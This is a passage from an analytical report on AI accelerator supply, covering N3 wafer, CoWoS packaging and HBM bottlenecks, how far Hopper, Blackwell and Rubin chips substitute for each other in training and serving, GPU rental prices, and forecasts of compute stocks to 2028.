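The shift happened partly because TSMC's packaging capacity grew by about 70% during 2025. New chip designs also needed more memory per packaging wafer. A CoWoS wafer full of H100s takes about 2.2 terabytes of HBM, one full of H200s 3.9 and one full of B300s 4.6. Nvidia's switch from H100s to B300s therefore doubled the memory needed to keep a packaging line busy. Nvidia's spending on HBM almost tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole HBM market roughly doubled.

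US export controls had the opposite effect because they stopped most Chinese purchases of HBM after December 2024. The share of HBM supply going to buyers outside the four designers (or unaccounted for) fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 15% in the next quarter. This freed memory for American designers without any factory changing what it made, but it could happen only once.

By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered N3 wafers the main bottleneck and thought CoWoS was easing. They also noted that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines are no use to it without dies to fill them. That month, Patel said phones and PCs had no more capacity to give up to AI. His claim goes further than the phone-wafer estimate from his company, SemiAnalysis, though SemiAnalysis did expect AI to take most of those wafers by 2027.

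Others disagreed about which input was scarcest. IFP, also writing in March, found severe shortages of all three. It cited TSMC saying that demand for N3 was three times capacity, Micron saying that it could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory, and Nvidia saying that CoWoS would be oversubscribed until at least mid-2026. By mid-year TechSoda thought the constraint had moved from packaging to HBM allocation, but TSMC's Wei said in July that packaging was holding back his customers. In September Chen reported that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all still scarce, and in October SK Hynix said its customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could provide.

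These accounts conflict less than they seem to. All three inputs can be sold out at once, meaning their suppliers have no capacity left to sell, without all three limiting output. The limiting inputs can differ between designers because each has reserved its own capacity. A designer with several products can also be limited by more than one input. In the second row of the table above, for example, an extra N3 wafer and an extra CoWoS wafer each add compute.

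The move to Rubin may help explain why packaging supply tightened again. A CoWoS wafer of Rubins holds 12 packages with 3.5 terabytes of HBM, compared with 16 packages and 4.6 terabytes for B300s. It also uses only two thirds of a logic wafer, compared with nearly nine tenths for B300s. As Nvidia makes more Rubins, it therefore needs more packaging for the same number of logic wafers and gigabytes of HBM. The shift does little to reduce demand on DRAM fabs, however, because HBM4 takes up to a third more wafer capacity per bit, which cancels out the smaller number of gigabytes per CoWoS wafer.

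Chip designers' trade-offs are better evidence of which input limits production than suppliers' statements. Some customers reportedly offered double the usual price for leading-edge wafers around the start of 2026, which suggests that wafers were limiting their output. By September Nvidia was reportedly moving Rubin Ultra to shorter memory stacks, which stretches the DRAM supply but uses more logic wafers and packaging slots. This suggests that Nvidia did not expect wafers or packaging to be scarcer than HBM in 2027, though rising HBM prices may also have influenced the decision.

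## Can many older chips do the work of fewer new ones?

The H100-equivalents used so far count 2.5 H100s as a full replacement for one B300, but benchmarks show that the ratio depends on the job. Training a large model takes about three Hoppers to replace each Blackwell, while serving the model to users can take anywhere from four to a hundred. Finished chips, like the factories that make them, are therefore not fully fungible, and a company short of Blackwells can't count on making up the difference with 2.5 Hoppers for each.

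### What 8-bit speed leaves out

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by comparing a chip's highest rated speed in 8-bit or longer number formats with the H100's. By this measure, about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips make one H100-equivalent. The count leaves out 4-bit arithmetic, memory, power and the links between chips. The table shows how much these omissions can matter, giving each figure as a multiple of the H100's.

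| Measure | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed (the H100-equivalent) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4-bit speed, against the H100's 8-bit speed | 5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Memory capacity | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The third row uses the H100's 8-bit speed because the chip has no 4-bit mode. The H100's memory bandwidth, 3.35 TB/s, comes from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and Rubin's is the reduced figure of 19.2 TB/s. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts Rubin's bandwidth before the reduction at 2.8 times the B300's, which implies about 8 TB/s for the B300.

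The links between chips differ even more. Eight H100s in a server exchange data at 450 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each, while Nvidia's Blackwell racks connect 72 chips at 900 GB/s each. Data that leaves the server or rack travels over an ordinary network at roughly 50–100 GB/s per chip. Eight H100s share 0.64 terabytes of closely linked memory, and a rack of 72 B300s shares about 20.7. DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 0.67 terabytes in 8-bit form, so it doesn't quite fit in one H100 server. Better links can partly make up for weaker chips, which is why Huawei connects many of its slower chips into large systems.

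### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset, with thousands of chips working in step on the same calculation. The chips' arithmetic speed, how quickly they can exchange results, and how often a failure stops the run matter most.

MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, times how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed accuracy. In November 2025, Nvidia reported that 2,560 Blackwells had trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as its earlier result with the same number of Hoppers. Speed per Blackwell had risen 42% since the previous round, through Nvidia's first use of 4-bit arithmetic and other software changes. Before those changes, a Blackwell was about 2.1 times as fast as a Hopper. H100-equivalents imply a ratio of 2.5, between the two results. The Hopper results came from earlier rounds, so newer software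 might speed up Hoppers too.

Using more chips also reduces how much work each one does. In the same round, Nvidia's system ran 8.5 times as fast when it grew from 512 to 5,120 Blackwells, an efficiency of 85%. If Hoppers lost efficiency at the same rate, tripling their number would reduce the output of each chip by about 7%. Matching 2,560 Blackwells would then take about 8,300 Hoppers rather than 7,680.

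Failures also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip, with its share of the network, stops the run once every 50,000 hours, and that each stop wastes ten minutes. A run on 10,000 Blackwells would stop every five hours and lose about 3% of its time. A run on 30,000 Hoppers would stop every 100 minutes and lose about 10%. However, newer hardware can be less reliable. Ibarra and colleagues report that the copper connections in early Blackwell racks had many reliability problems.

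Chips with the same 8-bit rating can also train at different speeds. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that B300 racks trained models significantly faster than B200 racks, which it credited to the B300's larger memory and power budget. Software alone raised the B300's training speed on another large model, DeepSeek-V3, by a factor of 1.3 in three months. Even then, each chip delivered about 1.65 petaFLOP/s, a third of its rated 8-bit speed.

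Rubin's advantage in training is harder to predict because it depends on how much of the work developers can move to lower-precision formats. Its lead over Blackwell is much smaller in 16-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit. For pretraining, H100-equivalents are a reasonable guide when comparing Hopper with Blackwell, but they may overstate Rubin's performance.

### Serving users

Chips serve a request in two stages. First they read the prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic. Then they write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires loading model parameters and the conversation record from memory, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this stage. Operators can process many users' requests together, which produces more tokens per chip but delivers them more slowly to each user.

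*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested chips from several generations with current serving software, running the two stages on separate groups of chips. In the next table, the first two rows come from NVIDIA, which used an earlier version of the same benchmark. The third and fourth rows come from the *InferenceX v2* results for DeepSeek R1. The last two combine Ibarra and colleagues' costs per token with their hourly ownership costs, $3.57 for a Rubin and $1.84 for a B200 in a rack.

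| Comparison | Model and speed per user | Measured throughput ratio per chip | Ratio implied by 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 against H200 | Llama 3.3 70B, 50 tokens a second | More than 4 | 2.5 |
| B200 rack against H200 | DeepSeek R1 | 15 | 2.5 |
| B200 rack against H100 | DeepSeek R1, 75 tokens a second | Up to 55 | 2.5 |
| B300 rack against H100 | DeepSeek R1, 116 tokens a second | Up to 100 | 2.5 |
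| Rubin rack against B200 rack | DeepSeek R1, up to 100 tokens a second | About 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Rubin rack against B200 rack | DeepSeek R1, 200–250 tokens a second | About 5.8 | 3.5 |

The hundredfold gap is real but unusual, because providers typically served DeepSeek R1 at about 35 tokens a second, a speed at which Hopper does much better. At 40 tokens a second, Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar of ownership cost as Hopper, compared with 65 times at 116 tokens a second. Even 9.7 times is far more than the chips' ratio in H100-equivalents, and the gap per chip is larger still because a Blackwell costs more per hour than a Hopper.

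4-bit arithmetic explains only a small part of the gap, which was still up to 65-fold when both generations used 8-bit numbers. The links between chips explain more. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters. In a Blackwell rack, 32 chips can share one copy of the model, each loading about 21 billion parameters. If the chips work in separate groups of eight, each group needs its own copy, and each chip has to load about 84 billion parameters. At 60 tokens a second for each user, a B200 in a 72-chip rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-chip server. By 130 tokens a second the difference had nearly vanished, because so few users shared the system that the links were no longer the limit.

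Memory capacity can matter as much. The B200 and B300 are rated at the same 8-bit speed, so an export rule based on it would treat them alike. But SemiAnalysis found that a rack of B300s, which have 50% more memory, gave up to 2.31 times the performance per dollar of B200s on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each B300 cost 20% more to own, so its performance per chip was up to about 2.8 times as high.

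This result bears on Nvidia's reported move to shorter memory stacks. If the same DRAM supplies 50% more chips, their total output still falls if each chip loses more than a third of its output. In this test, the chip with a third less memory lost almost two thirds. The loss would often be smaller. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that the two chips performed similarly per dollar on the same model in single eight-chip servers.

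Quilici and colleagues tested a more demanding kind of serving by replaying 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff had used Claude Code, a coding agent that keeps adding to a long conversation as it works. The B300 gave 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when it served few users at once. With more users, the conversations no longer fitted in its HBM, and fetching them from the server's ordinary memory caused long delays.

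Hopper is also at a disadvantage because developers write software for newer chips first. Blackwell can't run Hopper's kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, so engineers had to write new ones. Quilici and colleagues say Hopper runs the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 poorly partly because nobody has concentrated on tuning it for that model. Blackwell may age better, since Rubin can run its kernels. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, will again need many new kernels.

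The Rubin results are early measurements that the cloud company CoreWeave made on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis did not verify them. CoreWeave advertised ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a B200 rack, but the comparison used 2025 software for the older chip. Against a B300 rack with July 2026 software, Ibarra and colleagues found a lead of about two times at up to 100 tokens a second and about four times near 200. Comparisons on agent workloads in September or later may differ again, because Rubin's larger bandwidth should help most with long conversations.

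Epoch AI's own work confirms that 8-bit speed is a poor measure of serving capacity. Its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for this work.

The choice of measure can change how much of the world's capacity appears to be in older chips. For a company with 4 million H100s and 2.4 million B300s, the H100s make up 40% of capacity in H100-equivalents, which count each B300 as 2.5 H100s. If each B300 serves as many users as 15 H100s, the H100s make up 10% of serving capacity. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues against a single measure and proposes separate scaling models for each chip architecture. For this report's questions,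 separate totals for pretraining and serving would remove most of the error from using one measure.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work. The model makes many attempts at a task, which resembles serving, and a program or another model scores them. The chips then update the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely, which resembles pretraining.

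Older chips could be useful for generating attempts in reinforcement learning because separate groups of chips can work independently between updates, and no user is waiting for an answer. Long coding tasks reduce this advantage because they fill the chips' memory, as agents' conversations do. Scoring the attempts often runs on ordinary processors, as when a test checks whether a program works. Chiam and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is one of the workloads increasing the number of ordinary processors needed per accelerator.

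None of the seven benchmarks in which Nvidia reported MLPerf training results in June 2026 covers reinforcement learning, so the exchange rate between Hoppers and Blackwells for that work is uncertain. In an invented example, a group of Hoppers spends 50% of its time making attempts, 30% updating the model and 20% waiting for ordinary processors to score the attempts. If the same number of Blackwells makes attempts 15 times as fast and updates the model three times as fast, but waits just as long, it finishes in a third of the time. Three Hoppers then replace one Blackwell, despite the large gap in serving. Without the waiting, it would take six.

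### Rents and the working life of older chips

If old chips were of little use, their rental prices should fall as better ones become available. The H100's rental price fell until late 2025, then rose.

| Date | Price measure | Dollars per H100 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Amazon's on-demand list price | Often above 7.50 |
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | 3.06 |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | 2.36 |
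| October 2025 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | 2.35 |
| Late May 2026 | Silicon Data index | 2.64 |

Amazon's price comes from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, and the contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The earlier Silicon Data figures come from Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025), and the latest come from an unofficial guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. The three measures cover different kinds of rental, so only changes within one measure are reliable. Both SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data show prices rising into 2026. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that on-demand Hopper rents were still rising almost two generations after the chip's release.

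SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts, in some cases through 2028, at the price they had agreed two or three years before. It also says that H100s can offer the best price-performance for some training. That is plausible because some customers were trying to rent B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour, about six times the contract price of an H100, although a B200 trains only about three times as fast. This comparison exaggerates the H100's advantage, because the B200 price is for short-term rental and the H100 price is for a one-year contract.

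But high rents don't show that the chips are close substitutes, because in a general shortage the price of every chip rises, including chips that do the job badly. SemiAnalysis itself expects all compute to find buyers during such a shortage, whatever its relative performance. Epoch AI estimated around the same time that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Higher costs also contributed to the rise in rents. Server makers raised their prices sharply in January 2026 as memory became more expensive, and some operators delayed new clusters, which made existing Hoppers scarcer but no more useful.

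Relative prices are a better test. If 2.5 H200s could always replace one B200, a B200 should rent for about 2.5 times as much as an H200. The investor Tunguz reports that the gap between their rents fell to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 and widened to $1.80 by spring 2026. If an H200 had rented for $2.50 an hour throughout, the B200's rent would have gone from 1.1 to 1.7 times the H200's. B200 and H100 rents also moved separately. The Silicon Index guide reports that H100 rents rose 10% around the turn of the year while B200 rents stayed flat, and that B200 rents rose 24% in March 2026 while H100 rents barely moved.

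These movements suggest that the chips are only partial substitutes, at least over a few months. Contracts, software and availability tie customers to one kind of chip, and some of the low B200 prices in late 2025 probably reflected immature software. A better test will come if Blackwell and Rubin supply grows faster than demand. If Hopper rents then fall much faster than rents for newer chips, the shortage was keeping Hopper rents up.

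Owners spread a chip's cost over its expected working life. Financial analysts who expected Hopper rents to collapse criticised cloud companies in 2025 for assuming a life of six years. A chip that entered service in 2023 and has a contract through 2028 will have been in use for about five years, so six now looks reasonable for Hopper. SemiAnalysis still publishes a rental index for the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. But how long chips stay in use during a shortage is a poor guide to how long they will stay in use after it ends.

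While sales grow quickly, the exact lifetime of chips has little effect on estimates of the world's total compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At a steady 2.5 times a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of all the computing power ever sold, so assuming that chips retire after four years rather than six changes the total by about 2%. If growth slowed to a steady 1.3 times a year, chips more than four years old would eventually make up about 35%, and retirement would greatly affect the total.

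### Sites short of power

An old chip is cheap to keep running if its owner has spare electricity and space. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, its electricity costs about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is a small part of its rent, which is above $2 an hour. The owner has already paid for the chip, so it makes sense to run it until the rent no longer covers electricity, space and repairs.

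This changes when the site can't get more power, because each old chip then uses power that a newer one could use. By SemiAnalysis's figures, 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 B300s. On the assumption above, the same power could run about 36,000 H100s. It could run only 15,000–20,000 Rubins, at the 2.5–3.3 kilowatts per chip estimated earlier.

| Chips in a 50-megawatt site | Number | H100-equivalents |
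|---|---|---|
| H100 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 15,000–20,000 | 130,000–175,000 |

The differences can be larger for serving. NVIDIA says B300 racks deliver up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper, though such figures depend heavily on the model and the speed per user.

The decision to replace old chips also depends on what they earn. One Rubin uses about as much power as two H100s, which together rent for $4.70 an hour at the March 2026 contract price. Owning and running the Rubin costs $3.57 an hour. The owner therefore gains by replacing the H100s if the Rubin rents for more than about $8.27, or 3.5 times as much as one H100. A Rubin is more than 3.5 times as fast as an H100 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so replacement probably pays if rents roughly follow speed. This threshold is slightly too high because it ignores the running costs saved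 on the H100s, but it is too low for halls built for air-cooled servers, where the owner has to install liquid cooling and loses income during the work.

Quilici and colleagues say that AI labs now find power harder to obtain than money, which makes replacing old chips with new ones more attractive. But Rubins are also scarce, and an operator will install one at a site with spare power before using it to replace H100s that still earn rent. Operators are therefore likely to remove old chips first from sites where power is limited, and may move some to sites with spare power instead of scrapping them.

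## How do substitution assumptions change forecasts of compute supply?

How soon operators replace their H100s depends on how many Rubins TSMC and its suppliers can make. Common methods of forecasting supply, all starting from data for 2025 and 2026, give between about 150 million and 720 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2028. Much of the gap comes from forecasters' often unstated assumptions about factories switching between products.

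### Trends, spending and factory capacity

The simplest method extends past growth. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* put the growth of the world's computing capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Quarterly sales have grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5 times a year, after a sixfold surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Three more years at the 3.3 times rate since 2022 would bring that total to 719 million, more than double the 313 million from using the 2.5 times rate since 2024.

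A forecaster who extends a trend assumes any switching that contributed to past growth will continue at the same pace, which is sometimes impossible. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers spent 2.6 times as much on HBM in 2025 as in 2024, while the whole HBM market grew by a factor of 1.9. The remaining factor of 1.3 came from the designers taking a larger share of the supply. They already take about nine tenths of it, so a larger share can add at most another factor of 1.1.

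The timing of chip generations also distorts trends. Epoch AI found signs of slowing growth since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had not recorded Rubin sales by its quarter ending in July. A trend fitted during a lull will probably underestimate growth, and one fitted just after Rubin arrives in volume will probably overestimate it.

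The second method divides expected spending by the price of compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the largest cloud companies were raising capital spending by about 70% a year and that chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI widened this to two to three times because compute had roughly tripled in 2025, when spending grew at a similar rate.

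This method assumes that an extra dollar always buys extra compute at the trend price, which requires factories to be able to switch to whatever buyers want. In a shortage, some of the extra money only raises prices. Two years of 70% annual growth in spending would multiply annual compute purchases by 4.9 if cost-effectiveness kept improving by 30% a year, by 2.9 if it stopped improving, and by 2.0 if compute became 20% more expensive each year. The last case is possible, since TrendForce expects HBM contract prices for 2027 to rise steeply.

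Spending is hard to forecast. Deloitte, a consultancy, estimated that AI data centres would cost $400 billion in 2026 and perhaps $1 trillion a year by 2028. By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, though the two figures may cover different things. The growth may also be hard to sustain. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

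The third method starts from the supply of wafers, packaging and HBM and divides by what each chip needs. The forecaster must choose which chips the capacity will make, so the assumption about switching is easier to find. EnergyNow (2026) describes a forecast of this kind by the energy analytics firm Enverus, which expects annual AI chip production to rise from about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18–35 GW. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of the world's EUV lithography passes in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030. It expects the growth to come mainly from new machines rather than capacity taken from other products.

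### What forecasters predicted and what happened

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether limits on power, chips, data and communication speed would allow the compute used to train the largest models to keep growing fourfold each year. It estimated that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, after allowing for chips that other companies would own or that would serve users. Epoch AI identified packaging and HBM as the limits on chip production at the time and expected power to become the tightest limit overall.

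Epoch AI reached the estimate by combining manufacturers' planned expansion with expected hardware improvements. This assumes that packaging and memory lines switch to each new generation about as fast as designers release it. So far they have roughly kept pace, although N3 wafers also became a limit on supply in 2026, alongside packaging and HBM.

The forecast can't be checked until 2030, but chip supply is growing fast enough to meet it. Epoch AI assumed that one company could gather 10–40% of the supply, so 100 million chips for one run imply a world total of 250 million to 1 billion. To reach that range by the end of 2030, supply would have to grow 1.7 to 2.2 times a year from 20 million at the end of 2025. But the original range is so wide that even a large change in growth might not prove it wrong.

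Dean (2025) made more specific predictions in *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He expected compute per unit of chip area to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and the chip area produced to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year. Unusually, he put a number on the difficulty of switching. He expected packaging and HBM capacity to double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing, including lower yields and lines that had to change over to new products.

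Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million sold. About 16 million of the 20 million were in operation if installation takes a quarter. Dean's total was close partly because his starting stock was too high and his growth rate too low. He put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million and expected it to grow 2.1 times in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies a starting stock of about 6.7 million.

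Dean's allowance for switching was probably too large for 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that CoWoS output grew 1.8 times, from about 350,000 wafers in 2024 to 640,000 in 2025, and that a wafer of B300s carries 37% more compute than a wafer of H200s. Together these would allow compute output to grow up to 2.5 times, compared with 2.2 times at Dean's rates. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7 times.

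Dean's forecast for logic wafers shows how pooling capacity can hide a shortage. He estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2023. He reasoned that even if their use doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% by 2027, so wafers were very unlikely to limit production before then. Doubling from 3% gives 24% in 2026, when AI used about 90,000 N3 wafers a month. That was 26% of a combined capacity of roughly 340,000, excluding the N5 wafers used for Blackwells but including processors and networking chips, which Dean left out.

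Dean's estimate of AI's share was therefore roughly right or somewhat low, but the conclusion he drew from it was wrong. He treated N5 and N3 as one pool, although they are separate over a year or two, and nearly every large accelerator family moved to N3 at once. AI's share was 26% of the combined pool but 60% of N3. Dean correctly expected wafers to slow production, though he put this after 2027, about two years too late.

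He also expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but it is four times as fast in that format and 8.75 times as fast in 8-bit. His totals of 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027 look low. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the stock will be about 50 million at the end of the year, in the middle of the 40–60 million implied by Epoch AI's May forecast.

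Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2026 for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, is newer and extends further. It starts from an AI Futures Project estimate of 435 GW of AI compute by 2030 and lowers it because of an expected shortage of EUV machines. It forecasts that annual growth will fall from about 2.2 times to 1.25 times by 2031, and that the world's AI compute will rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW. It reports that the AI Futures Project's own forthcoming work also assumes slower growth.

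The Europe 2031 forecast depends heavily on how much EUV capacity AI can take from other products. Europe 2031 estimates that 700 EUV machines could in theory produce chips for 780–870 GW between 2026 and 2031 if they made only AI chips. It considers 370 GW plausible because that is less than half of the theoretical output. Since 30 GW already existed, the forecast needs about 340 GW of new chips, or 39–44% of the theoretical output. At the 30% share Enverus expects, the same machines would produce only 230–260 GW.

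| Forecast | Date | Prediction | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run by 2030 | On course if the stock grows 1.7–2.2 times a year |
| Dean | April 2025 | 18 million in total at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 | About 20 million sold, then about 50 million |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Growth of 2–3 times in 2026 | 2.6 times in the latest year |
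| Enverus, via EnergyNow | June 2026 | 25 GW of chips produced in 2030 | Looks low if AI gets the N3 wafers that SemiAnalysis expects |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | About 370 GW in total by 2031 | Too early to judge |

### From the end of 2026 to the end of 2028

A simple projection isolates the effect of the switching assumption. It starts with 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and uses the B300 and Rubin to represent all new production. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B300 is worth 2.5 H100s and a Rubin is worth 8.75.

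The projection uses published capacity figures where they exist. N3 capacity reaches 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027, and the projection holds it there. Epoch AI's packaging series ends with a forecast of 90,000–110,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026. The projection starts from the midpoint, 100,000, and adds 34,000 a year, the increase expected during 2026. It assumes that AI designers get 85% of the total, about their share in late 2025, which gives them 1.19 million CoWoS wafers in 2027 (117,000 × 12 × 0.85) and 1.54 million in 2028 (151,000 × 12 × 0.85).

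With the package counts and yields used earlier, a CoWoS wafer produces either 14.9 good B300s (37 H100-equivalents) or 11.2 good Rubins (98 H100-equivalents). As a check, the same method gives 31.5 million H100-equivalents for 2026 if every package is a B300, close to the roughly 30 million implied by the stock's growth from 20 million to about 50 million. The match is partly luck, because the real mix included many other chips.

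If capacity stays with its present generation, every line goes on making Blackwells:

- 2027: 1.19 million wafers × 37 = 44 million H100-equivalents
- 2028: 1.54 million wafers × 37 = 57 million

Rubins have been shipping in volume since the third quarter of 2026, so this assumption is already false. But forecasters make it whenever they multiply future packaging capacity by today's compute per wafer. A milder version assumes that AI keeps its 2026 allocation of 90,000 N3 wafers a month for Rubins and that everything else goes into B300s. The total at the end of 2028 is then 227 million rather than 151 million.

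If capacity converts at announced rates, AI takes 86% of N3 output, the share Chiam and colleagues expect for 2027. AI then gets about 172,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 181,000 in 2028, including wafers from N5 lines that TSMC converts. Chips go on sale about four months after their wafers leave the fab, so chips sold in 2027 use four months of wafers at the 2026 rate and eight at the 2027 rate. Each N3 wafer supports 6.4 Rubins, the whole-system figure derived earlier.

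- 2027: (4 × 90,000 + 8 × 172,000) × 6.4 = 11.1 million Rubins, with enough packaging left for 2.9 million B300s
- 2028: (4 × 172,000 + 8 × 181,000) × 6.4 = 13.7 million Rubins, with enough packaging left for 4.7 million B300s

If capacity moves freely to its best use, every package is a Rubin, and output is 13.3 million Rubins in 2027 and 17.2 million in 2028. The 2028 output would require 224,000 N3 wafers a month, more than TSMC's entire planned capacity. Phone makers would have to leave N3 completely, and TSMC would have to convert N5 lines faster than it has announced.

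| Assumption | Output in 2027 | Output in 2028 | Total at end of 2028 | Total counted in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with Blackwell | 44 | 57 | 151 | 151 |
| Converts at announced rates | 105 | 131 | 286 | 168 |
| Moves freely to Rubin | 117 | 150 | 317 | 172 |

All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents. The highest total is 2.1 times the lowest, a difference of 166 million, and most of that difference is between the first two rows. Free movement adds only 11% to the total under the announced plans, because those plans already allocate most N3 wafers to AI.

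In 16-bit arithmetic, the highest total is only 14% above the lowest, because Rubin's lead over the B300 is much smaller than in 8-bit. Forecasts of 16-bit training compute therefore depend much less on how quickly Rubin replaces Blackwell than forecasts in 8-bit units do.

Growth of 2.5 times a year gives 313 million, and the spending method, in which annual purchases grow 2.2 times a year from 30 million in 2026, gives about 263 million. Both totals are close to the two rows with switching, so forecasters who use either method are assuming that factories convert to Rubin, whether or not they say so. The older trend gives 719 million, more than double what the packaging lines could produce even if they could switch freely between chip generations.

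The projection also casts doubt on Enverus's forecast of 25 GW in 2030. A Rubin draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, so the 11.1 million Rubins in the middle row would draw about 25 GW by themselves. On announced plans, the industry would reach that level in 2027. Enverus probably counts only the chips' power, since the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Dean estimates for 2023 would draw about 1.4 GW, near Enverus's 1.2 GW. Either AI will get far fewer N3 wafers than SemiAnalysis expects, or Enverus was wrong to assume that little capacity would move from other products to AI.

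Three of the projection's inputs are especially uncertain. The first is the share of N3 wafers that goes to Rubins. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. By SemiAnalysis's figures, an N3 wafer yields about 32 H100-equivalents if used for TPU v7s and 56 if used for Rubins. If a third of AI's N3 wafers went to chips like the TPU v7, the middle total would fall by about 30 million H100-equivalents.

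The projection also depends on the number of Rubins per wafer. Ordinary yields would allow 11 rather than 6.4, in which case N3 would no longer limit production and the second and third rows would be the same. The last assumption is memory per chip. TrendForce's forecast of HBM supply in 2027 is enough for that year's chips in all three rows, but only because the projection gives every chip 288 GB. If chips had more memory, HBM would become the limit sooner.

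### Counting the same capacity twice

In the projection, both generations share one total of packaging capacity, so forecasters who estimate each generation separately can count the same wafers twice. In 2027, 1.19 million CoWoS wafers could produce either 44 million H100-equivalents of B300s or 117 million of Rubins. Adding the two gives 161 million, which is 38% more than the lines could make even if they produced only Rubins.

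Double-counting is easy to miss because the two estimates can look independent. B300s use N5 wafers and Rubins use N3 wafers, so a forecaster who starts from logic may find enough wafers for both. The two chips compete only for packaging and memory. Double-counting can also happen within one node. A quarter of the 2026 phone wafers could make 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs, but a forecaster who added both to the supply would count those wafers twice.

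By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) fell from about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 681,000 in the fourth, when it sold its first 201,000 B200s, the next generation. A forecast that added B200s to constant Hopper sales would have been about 110,000 chips too high. But the fall in Hopper sales freed only about 4,000 CoWoS wafers, while the B200s needed around 13,500, so new packaging lines must have supplied most of the difference. These estimates are uncertain, and the actual fall in Hopper sales could be smaller or larger.

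Sales of the old generation also don't always decline steadily. Epoch AI notes that Blackwell had reached about 70% of Nvidia's sales by April 2025, when the transition was nearly complete, yet sales of Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) rose in the following quarter. A forecaster who had moved all of Hopper's capacity to Blackwell by then would have left out chips that Nvidia went on to sell.

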